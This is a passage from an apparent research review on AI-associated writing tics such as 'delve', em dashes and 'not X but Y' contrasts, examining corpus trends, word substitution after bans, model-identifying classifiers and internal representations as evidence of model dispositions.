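For "delve", the estimates are negative in all four collections but not statistically significant, because a single straight line can't fit a rise followed by a fall. A second calculation extends the earlier trend into 2023 and 2024 and measures how far the actual rate exceeded it. In AI abstracts, "delve" was 12.9 standard deviations above its trend.

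### Later arrivals

The words that rose while "delve" fell were not necessarily its replacements. In Hubarava and Ineichen's abstracts, "across" rose most consistently, with its trend steepening by 6.1 standard deviations a year in AI and by 3.1 to 3.9 in the other fields. "While" and "align" also rose in every field. Some of this may predate ChatGPT, since moving the break in the trend to January 2021 still gives 4.8 for "across" in AI abstracts, although November 2022 produced the largest change in 19 of 20 such comparisons. Even if "across" is a tic, it is unrelated to "delve", because a preposition cannot take the place of a verb.

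The researchers did not count "dive into". The closest phrase on their list, "deep dive", did not replace "delve". Its trend became slightly less steep in AI abstracts and did not change significantly in the other three collections. However, "deep dive" is a noun, unlike "dive into", and is rather informal for an abstract.

Em dashes rose later than "delve". Their trend steepened in all four collections, but in 2023 and 2024 their frequency was not yet significantly above the old trend in any collection. Other scientific texts show a similar delay. In a pre-registered count of 69,632 medRxiv preprints, about 4 per cent of Discussion sections contained at least one em dash through 2023, 8.0 per cent in 2024 and 20.3 per cent in 2025.

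In CHI papers, dashes jumped from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000 words in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. Kosch and colleagues counted em dashes, en dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens together, so the increase cannot be the result of authors or publishers swapping one kind of dash for another. However, it rests on a single year, and they treat the 2026 figures as provisional.

The web as a whole shows the same order of events. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) uses 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The rates below are six-month averages from its data table, *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, and cover only pages published after ChatGPT's release. Negative parallelism is Pew's term for "it's not just X, it's Y".

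| Uses per 10,000 words | Em dash | AI-typical vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| July 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| January 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| July 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| January 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| July 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| January 2026 | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

Use of the vocabulary had more than doubled by January 2024 and has changed little since. Em dashes did not exceed their early 2023 rate until 2025, then rose by 78 per cent within a year. Negative parallelism nearly tripled but remains rare, and its rate dipped at the end of the period.

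The vocabulary total could have stayed steady even if no other words replaced "delve". Pew's list has 27 entries, including "key", "essential" and "significant", which are so common that "delve" could disappear without visibly changing the total. The table has no figures for single words, so we can't tell from it whether use of "delve" fell on the web.

### Do synonyms trade places?

Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, tested what they call the replacement hypothesis, that words rising in use displace their synonyms. If "crucial" takes up a larger share of all words, other words must take up a smaller share, and "essential" and "critical" are obvious candidates. They took 32 words known to have suddenly become more common, looked up their synonyms in Merriam-Webster's thesaurus and had GPT-4o mini choose the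 five that best suited an academic abstract. They then compared how often the words and their synonyms appeared in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024.

Most of the synonyms also became more common. "Essential" and "critical" rose along with "crucial", though less sharply, and "emphasize" and "highlight" rose along with "underscore". Galpin and colleagues conclude that abstracts now contain more of this kind of emphasis, and that "crucial" did not replace its synonyms.

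When some words take up a larger share of text, others must take up a smaller share. A barely noticeable decline in a word as common as "of" can offset many more uses of "crucial". Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" were declining. In CHI papers, "of" showed the clearest decline among function words, as phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" gave way to "user interface adaptation".

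Some synonyms did fall, including the plain word "important", which helps to reconcile the result with a later study that appears to contradict it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared language technology papers from 2020 to 2022 with those from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, 37,760 in all. They describe several changes as lexical replacement: "use" fell and "utilize" rose, "good" fell and "comprehensive" rose, and "then" fell and "subsequently" rose. In both studies, plain words became less common as more formal ones, often several at once, became more common.

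Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used. Many of the everyday words that had changed most in the published papers also changed in the paraphrases, but technical terms almost never did. Because a paraphrase keeps the original's topic, this is good evidence that the model's preferences contributed to the stylistic changes in the papers.

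The evidence that particular words replaced each other is weaker. "Comprehensive" is hardly a synonym of "good", since a comprehensive survey can be a bad one, and counting both words doesn't show that one appeared where the other used to be. "Utilize" is a better case because Miletić and Falk examined its meaning. In one group of similar sentences, where it meant using something to its full potential, 60 per cent of the examples came from the earlier period. In another, where it simply meant "use", 56 per cent came from the later one. "Utilize" seems to have replaced "use" in some sentences, though the shift is modest.

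Both studies end in 2024, when "delve" was still at its peak in CHI papers, so they show which words AI-typical vocabulary displaced as it spread. Finding what replaced "delve" would require monthly rates for the whole group, including "explore", "examine" and "dive into", from before March 2024 to well after it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) takes a related approach to news in ten languages, tracking words under three concepts, including emphasis and importance, but its yearly figures also end in 2024.

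Another way to look for substitution is to check whether two words rarely appear in the same paper. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found that 59.3 per cent of biomedical papers from 2024 that contained "delve" also contained "underscore". That fits a common source for both words better than one replacing the other, but the words have different meanings, so an author never had to choose between them. The same count for "delve" and "explore" would be a fairer test.

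"Rather than" is a plausible replacement for "not X but Y", since it can make the same contrast. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compares papers from a leading 2019 conference on language technology with preprints from 2026, and reports a rise in "rather than" and related constructions. Some of these constructions rose more than others, which could happen if writers were swapping one for another. However, a comparison of only two years can't show whether "rather than" became more common because another form had become notorious.

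### Why did "delve" decline?

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, attributes the turn in spring 2024 to authors who stopped using words that had just become known as signs of AI. The timing supports this. Gray points out that authors can ask a model to avoid certain words or replace the words themselves afterwards with synonyms. In the second case, the substitution would not be evidence of how the model behaves.

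Gray found that the share of journal articles whose full text contained words such as "pivotal", "noteworthy" and "invaluable" grew by an average of 26 per cent in 2023 and 87 per cent in 2024. This is weak evidence that these words replaced "delve", because he deliberately chose words that earlier researchers had not reported as declining, and their continued rise is therefore unsurprising.

Kosch and colleagues favour a different explanation, that newer models stopped producing the notorious words, because only some markers declined. This alone is weak evidence, since authors who avoided the best-known markers would have produced the same pattern. "Underscore" strengthens the argument because it kept rising even though it was also widely known as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward found a similar change between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with "delves" becoming much rarer and "underscore"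 far more common. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate".

Authors may therefore have started the decline, but a change of models better explains the later pattern. The published papers can't show whether developers acted against "delve" in particular, because the papers would look the same if new models had dropped the word for another reason.

A change of topic is a less likely cause. Topics can distort word counts, as when "tapestry" spiked in CHI papers in 1995 because researchers were studying a system of that name. But in 2024, "delve" occurred 0.59 times per 10,000 words in CHI papers that never mentioned language models, compared with 0.76 in those that did. Function words such as "of" and "across", which have little to do with topic, were enough to distinguish papers from before and after 2024 with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with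 0.581 for the same test at 2014, when nothing comparable had happened. New authors are harder to rule out, because the number of CHI papers rose from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026.

### Editing by human authors

Editing can hide a model's vocabulary, but its effects are hard to isolate. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites, many of which had announced rules against ChatGPT's answers. The use of 56 words typical of models rose by about 29 per cent relative to matched ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but did not rise on the third where they edited most.

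The same difference appeared among answers that nobody had edited, which is evidence against the explanation that editors removed the words. The difference also depended on how often people revised their own answers, while revisions by others added little. Another possible explanation is that sites where people often revise their own answers attract fewer ChatGPT users. Liu can't separate the two explanations because the data don't record who used a model.

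Successive versions of a preprint show editing more directly. Among 2026 preprints with more than one version, "rather than" was slightly more frequent in the latest version than in the first, although its frequency fell in about as many papers as it rose. Revision between versions evidently did not remove the phrase. However, an author who objected to it could have removed it before uploading the first version, and no public record would show the change.

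### What dated model outputs would add

The rate of a word in published writing combines several quantities. As a simplification,

$$R = (1 - u)h + ukm$$

where $u$ is the share of text that models drafted, $h$ is the rate in text by people, $m$ is the rate in the models' drafts and $k$ is the share of those uses that survive editing. A corpus gives only $R$.

Suppose that models drafted a fifth of the text in CHI papers in both 2024 and 2026, and that people kept using "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words. The observed rates of 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026 then require $km$ to fall from about 2.9 to nearly zero. That fall could come entirely from $k$, if authors began deleting the word, or entirely from $m$, if newer models stopped writing it. The overall rate could also drop below its 2022 level without people avoiding "delve". If the models never used the word, the overall rate would be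 0.056, which rounds to 0.06.

People's own use of these words can also change. Kosch and colleagues cite Yakura and colleagues, who found AI-associated words becoming more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. People may pick up a word from models and keep using it after models stop producing it.

If a possible successor such as "explore" becomes more common as "delve" declines, it may not be replacing "delve", because the new model may favour it for an unrelated reason. There is no comparison set of scientific papers written over the same years with models whose developers had left "delve" alone.

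A dated series of outputs from fixed model versions would at least measure $m$. A researcher could start with the 3,000 passages that Miletić and Falk published and give them, with the same prompts, to each version in order of release. If "delve" disappeared from the outputs between one version and the next, and from published papers some months later, the change of model would be enough to explain the decline. If the models kept writing "delve" while it disappeared from papers, the authors were probably removing it.

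The series could also show what replaces "delve". Where an old version changed "we study" to "we delve into", the next one might write "we explore" or "we examine", or leave "we study" unchanged. Totals for whole corpora can't provide this comparison.

Somebody has to save such outputs while the models are still available. The study of "rather than" was meant to include an earlier Claude model, but the interface it used no longer accepted the names of Claude 3 and 3.5. The outputs also have to come from fixed model versions, since a service can change the model behind an unchanged name.

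Even a complete series would leave the cause of a switch uncertain, because successive versions differ in many ways besides any measure against "delve".

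## What does persistent substitution show about a model's dispositions?

Published papers can't establish whether banning "delve" makes a model write "dive into" more often. Even if a controlled experiment showed that it does, it would be unclear what this revealed about the model's dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, and different words may express the same one. The substitution might reflect a disposition to announce topics or to use polished language, or it might happen only because removing one word raises the probabilities of the others.

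### Four readings of the same result

The simplest explanation for substitution is that banning or penalising a word shifts its probability to other words, and after an opening like "In this essay, we will", most of it goes to similar verbs. This would happen in any program that assigns probabilities to words, even one that only counts which word follows which in a collection of essays. Nobody would say that such a program has a disposition to announce topics, so substitution alone doesn't show that a language model has one.

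A bolder reading is that the model is disposed to make a certain move, such as announcing a topic, stressing importance or staging a contrast, and that any wording will do. The best evidence would be a replacement that shares only its function with the banned phrase. If a ban on "delve" led to essays that open with "The Silk Road has a fascinating history", rescaling probabilities at the verb couldn't explain the change.

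The model may instead have learned a preference for a register, the polished and emphatic tone that raters or reward models favoured. "Delve", "intricate" and "pivotal" serve different purposes but share this tone. The evidence for a register is that 814 words became more common in Juzek and Ward's tuned Llama, which is surely too many to belong to a few rhetorical moves.

The class may also be only the observer's grouping of several separate habits. A model could have learned "delve into" from one set of training examples and "dive into" from another, with no connection between them except that both fit the same place in a sentence. Words that seem to belong together don't always change together. For example, "delves" became less common, but "underscore" became more common.

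Rescaling is largely compatible with the other readings. It explains where the probability goes when a program blocks "delve", but not why "dive" and "explore" were already so probable. If a model gives topic-announcing verbs a combined probability of 0.75 at the start of essays on every subject, it already has a disposition to use them, and a researcher could measure that without banning anything. A sceptic can fairly say only that the ban adds no new evidence of the disposition.

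### What each reading predicts

Two invented sentences separate the readings better than "dive into", which both announces a topic and sounds polished. "This essay is about the Silk Road" announces a topic in plain words, while "Merchants carried silk along an intricate network of routes" sounds polished without announcing a topic. Suppose a researcher bans every polished announcement she can think of. If the model is disposed to announce topics, plain announcements should become more frequent. If it prefers the polished register, words like "intricate" should appear more often elsewhere in the essay. If the habits are separate, neither should change much more than under a placebo ban.

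| | Only rescaling | A move | A register | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement share, compared with proportional redistribution | Equal | Higher, because the model makes the move elsewhere in the text | Equal or lower, with a rise in polished words outside the class | Equal where the phrases compete for one slot, otherwise near zero |
| Class members that nobody listed or trained against | Rise only where they were already probable | Rise, whether plain or polished | Rise only if polished | Mostly stay level |
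| Other topics and languages | Depends on the probabilities in each context | The move recurs wherever the text has room for it | Strongest where raters rewarded the tone | Each phrase has its own pattern |
| Suppression of the whole class | The next most probable text follows, whatever its job | New wordings for the same job | Polished words with other jobs | A real reduction |
| Change to one internal representation | No prediction | All wordings of the move become rarer, but other polished words don't | Polished words of every kind become rarer, but plain announcements don't | One phrase becomes rarer and the rest stay |

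The first row applies only to a block, and it requires both the model's probabilities before the ban and a count of replacements. Neither the study of character names nor the one by Paech and colleagues includes both. A wider range of research is relevant to the other rows, although most of the researchers were asking different questions.

### Recognising a model after its words have changed

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It named the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They repeated the test with four smaller open models, in both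 instruction-tuned and base versions, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

They then altered the texts to find out what the classifier relied on. GPT-4o mini did the paraphrasing, translating and summarising.

| Accuracy of the classifier (%) | Five chat models | Four tuned open models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
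| Words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Vocabulary alone identifies a model quite well, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only about eight points for the chat models. A much simpler program that used single words and pairs of words reached 85.5 per cent accuracy. The phrases that best distinguished the models were often used for transition or emphasis, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude, and a ban could remove any of them.

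However, the classifier still reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on translated texts, in which almost every English word had been replaced. Sun and colleagues conclude that models also differ in what their texts mean. If so, a model's habits go beyond a preference for particular words and phrases.

The result is weaker evidence for a disposition to make certain moves. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, so the clues in the translations may differ from those in the originals. A faithful translation also preserves more than moves, including the choice of facts, their order and the amount of detail. When the researchers asked a language model to compare the texts, it described ChatGPT's as more detailed and Claude's as more concise, and that difference might be enough to tell many translations apart. Accuracy fell most for summaries, which would probably leave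 out empty announcements but would also leave out detail.

The closest thing to a ban in the study was an instruction to the open models to answer in plain text, without lists, bold type or other formatting. Accuracy in identifying the models fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 per cent, because their other habits still distinguished them. This shows that those habits persisted, which is consistent with all four readings.

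Sun and colleagues also showed that one model can easily acquire another's style. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the opposite test, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier distinguished the copies 98.9 per cent of the time.

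A model can therefore pick up a whole style of writing by imitation, without any rater choosing between its answers. OpenAI suspects that mentions of goblins spread in a similar way, through fine-tuning data. Imitation complicates the argument from 814 words becoming more frequent together, because the model may have learned one preference or copied many separate habits from the same texts.

### Topics, genres and languages

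Sun and colleagues tested whether the clues depended on the prompts by training classifiers on answers to one of four collections of prompts and applying them, without retraining, to answers from the other three. Accuracy for the four tuned open models ranged from 88.3 to 99.1 per cent, so at least some clues must have carried over from one kind of request to another.

Individual tics appear to depend more on the kind of text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counted contrasts such as "not X, but Y" in English texts written by three Claude models of different sizes and by people.

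| Contrasts per 10,000 words | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The models used the figure more than twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a sixth as often in informal answers. A fixed preference for the figure should have raised its rate in every genre, so the pattern better fits a preference for a grand register, or a disposition to use contrasts specifically when persuading. But the samples are small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres compared. The human speeches also include some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so the difference in speeches could partly reflect how style has changed over a century or two.

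The habit also occurs in Italian. In argumentative essays, the Claude models produced 56.9 contrasts per 10,000 Italian words, compared with about 12 in the human baseline, the 18th-century author Beccaria. In English, the model and human rates for such essays were similar. If a single disposition causes the habit in both languages, it must be much stronger in Italian, unless the prompts or the choice of human authors caused the difference.

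Suppression doesn't necessarily carry over from one language to another. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an Antislop version of Gemma concentrated only half as heavily on its most common English story openings as the original did, but its most common Spanish opening was unchanged. These look like two separate habits, but the Antislop method is designed to hold most logits close to their old values, so it might not change the Spanish opening even if both openings had a common source.

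If the register belongs to the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to play, it should be weakest in languages where that character is least developed. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the model's internal representation of this character across languages. The representation's cosine similarity to the English version was 0.918 in languages with plenty of training text, 0.860 in a middle group and 0.713 in languages with little. Counting tics in the same languages would show whether they become rarer as the similarity falls.

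### Who decides which words belong together?

One objection is that a tic class reflects the analyst's judgement. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, two people marked possible corrective contrasts in 206 short Italian passages, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35. There is also some direct evidence that models group words differently from their readers.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B. Each invented word started with the embedding of an ordinary word. They then trained only these new embeddings, using requests that ended with "Give me a ~ answer", with the invented word in place of the ~, followed by answers with a certain property, such as being one sentence long. In most cases, including the invented word in new questions then produced answers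 with that property.

In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of an invented word that made it give one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they replaced the invented word with this suggestion and asked for "a lack answer", Gemma wrote an average of 15.8 sentences, compared with 42.9 without the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the invented word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they have the same effect on a model but people see no apparent relation between them.

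Not every odd word works. "Record", another suggested synonym, had no effect on the number of sentences, while "statement" closed 86 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Some words that people would accept as synonyms also failed. Gemma suggested "detailed" for the invented word used to request long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter.

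Some of these synonyms may reflect the word that training started from. The invented word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These are closer in meaning to "accurate" than to "short", although all four shortened the answers.

Hewitt and colleagues' results show that a thesaurus is an unreliable guide to which words are equivalent for a model, which is another reason to profile all of its output after a ban. But they tested words as instructions, so their results don't show that a model treats "delve" and some unexpected word as equivalent when it writes.

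Synonyms don't always become more or less common together in human speech, either. Anderson and colleagues compared about 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more frequent on average, while 87 of their synonyms rose by only about 3 per cent, which could be chance. Among the twenty, "boast" more than doubled in frequency and "crucial" fell by a quarter. Speakers evidently pick up particular words without adopting their synonyms, and a model might do the same.

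The analyst's judgement matters less if the class predicts something new. A researcher could define the class from half of its members, ban those, and check whether the other half become more frequent than proportional redistribution would predict. An arbitrary grouping would be unlikely to pass this test repeatedly.

### Directions and features inside a model

The habits could also share an internal representation. Researchers can look for one in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They subtract the average activations for texts without a property from the average for texts with it, which gives a direction for that property, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the property, and subtracting it should weaken it.

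In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors that make a model write one noun in place of a related one, such as "bank" for "treasury". They computed each vector from the difference between the model's activations for two kinds of clue list, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for "treasury" reliably led to "bank" where the model would have written "treasury", but where it would have written "lender", the output changed to another related word.

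Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for five related words and tested the averaged vector on words they had left out. A language model scored how far each completion had shifted towards the target, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.79 for the words used to build the vector, 0.59 for the words left out and 0.23 for unrelated sentences. They suggest that the related words share part of their internal representation.

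This is about as close as the experiment comes to testing unseen members of a class, but there is a simpler explanation. Every vector in a set pushes the model towards the same target, and a general push towards "bank" would have more effect in a sentence about a vault than in one about a vaccination, even if "treasury" and "vault" had nothing in common inside the model.

The individual vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4, which doesn't settle the matter either. If $t$ stands for the target and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for two related words, and if all three have the same length and are unrelated to each other, then

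$$\cos(t - s_1,\; t - s_2) = \frac{t \cdot t}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert t \rVert \; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert t \rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The shared target could therefore explain all of the similarity. The experiment also used 15 common nouns, and the meaning of a noun, such as a place where money is kept, may have a more stable representation than the function of announcing a topic.

Some evidence suggests that a way of writing can have its own representation in a model. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. They compared scenes that models wrote freely with scenes written after being told to "show, don't tell", which means conveying an emotion through physical reactions and sensory detail without naming it. In each of the two models, Llama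 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they report a single feature that switches the prose from telling to showing when amplified.

Presa and de Oliveira found a feature that produces "show, don't tell" writing when amplified. Many different words can express this technique, so a disposition to make a rhetorical move would need this kind of representation. But they found no comparable feature for free indirect discourse, in which the narration slips into a character's thoughts, and in Llama they could produce joy and adoration only by combining several features. The correct interpretation of persistent substitution may therefore differ from one tic to another. Their amplification result also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when writing normally.

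*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) applies the same technique to generated books, searching an autoencoder's 82,944 features for ones that are active when a writing habit recurs. This correlation is a useful start, but showing that a feature contributes to the habit requires weakening the feature and checking whether the habit fades.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* proposes reducing "not X, but Y" by finding the direction that separates emphatic contrasts from plain paraphrases and subtracting it, but does not test this. The experiment would be most informative if researchers built the direction from sentences with "not" and then counted other contrasts, such as "less a tool than a partner", and polished words, such as "intricate". If the other contrasts became rarer but the polished words did not, this would support a disposition to stage contrasts. If both became rarer, a polished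 register would be the better explanation. If only the sentences with "not" became rarer, the different forms of contrast would look like separate habits.

The register could also be part of the chatbot's character as a whole. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction that separates a model's default character from the other roles it can play. In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the default end, and "dramatic" lies towards the other. If verbal tics belonged to the default character, moving the model away from it should make them all rarer. However, staged contrasts might become more frequent, because they are rather dramatic.

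*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that the same direction also affects base models, where it promotes helpful kinds of people and agreeable traits. Part of the character therefore seems to exist before preference training. If the same is true of the polished register, preference training may have selected and amplified a style that the model had already learned from human text.

### Can one instruction remove a disposition?

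A tic that disappears after one instruction may seem too shallow to count as a disposition. *Artificial Epanorthosis* added a line to its Italian prompts that asked for affirmative writing and gave examples of contrasts to avoid. The rate of contrasts fell by 72 per cent in speeches, 70 per cent in argumentative essays and 48 per cent in promotional texts, though the fall in promotional texts could be due to chance. The two larger Claude models entirely stopped using the forms of contrast that the paper counted. Forbidding markdown in the prompt was enough to remove nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes.

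A disposition is a tendency in certain circumstances, and an instruction changes the circumstances. Someone who talks loudly at home and whispers in a library still tends to talk loudly at home. If the contrasts return whenever the prompt lacks the instruction, the model has a stable default, even if users can easily override it.

How easily training can change the default itself is a separate question. *Artificial Epanorthosis* trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Qwen2.5 7B on 797 plainly written answers. The adapter lowered the rate of contrasts from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, so a little training nearly removed the habit. An earlier attempt with DPO and 570 pairs of answers raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9.

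With the adapter at half strength, contrasts vanished from speeches but still occurred at more than half their original rate in argumentative essays. At quarter strength, they became more frequent in promotional texts, rising from 68.5 to 96.0. If a single disposition produced the contrasts in all three genres, it should have weakened at a similar pace in each. These results are only a hint that the habits are separate, because they come from two prompts per genre with six answers each.

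Like most tests of a ban, these experiments counted only the suppressed forms, so they show that the construction is easy to remove but not whether the tendency that produces it is also easy to remove.

### Intention and endorsement

A tendency that survives every change of wording would still not show that a model intends anything. Glass is disposed to break, but it has no intention of breaking. *Artificial Epanorthosis* makes a similar point about rhetoric, drawing on the 19th-century French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier, who classed self-correction as a figure of thought, an operation that can be carried out in many wordings. On this view, a researcher can study what the figure does without knowing what the author meant by it, or whether any author meant anything.

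*Artificial Epanorthosis* leaves open whether a model's figures of speech count as real rhetoric. Those who say they don't can appeal to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Others reply that rhetoric is defined by its effect on the listener, and that a model's contrasts have that effect. Counting uses of "delve" and its replacements can't settle the question.

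A model's tendency to use a phrase doesn't show that it endorses the phrase. It might use the phrase constantly and still choose the version without it when comparing two drafts. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, rewriting drafts affirmatively removed every contrast the program could detect. This doesn't show disapproval of the contrasts, because the rewriting followed an instruction.

Asking the model about its habits is also unreliable. One of Hewitt and colleagues' invented words made "like" about 9 per cent of Gemma's words, which is very close to a verbal tic. The researchers asked Gemma what the invented word meant, had another model condense its answers into an instruction, and gave Gemma that instruction in place of the word. The instruction reproduced only 32 per cent of the increase in "like", whereas the invented word had reproduced all of it. For flattery, the same procedure reproduced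 the full effect. Gemma could therefore describe some of its trained behaviour well enough to reproduce it, but its description of the habit most like "delve" was among the least accurate.
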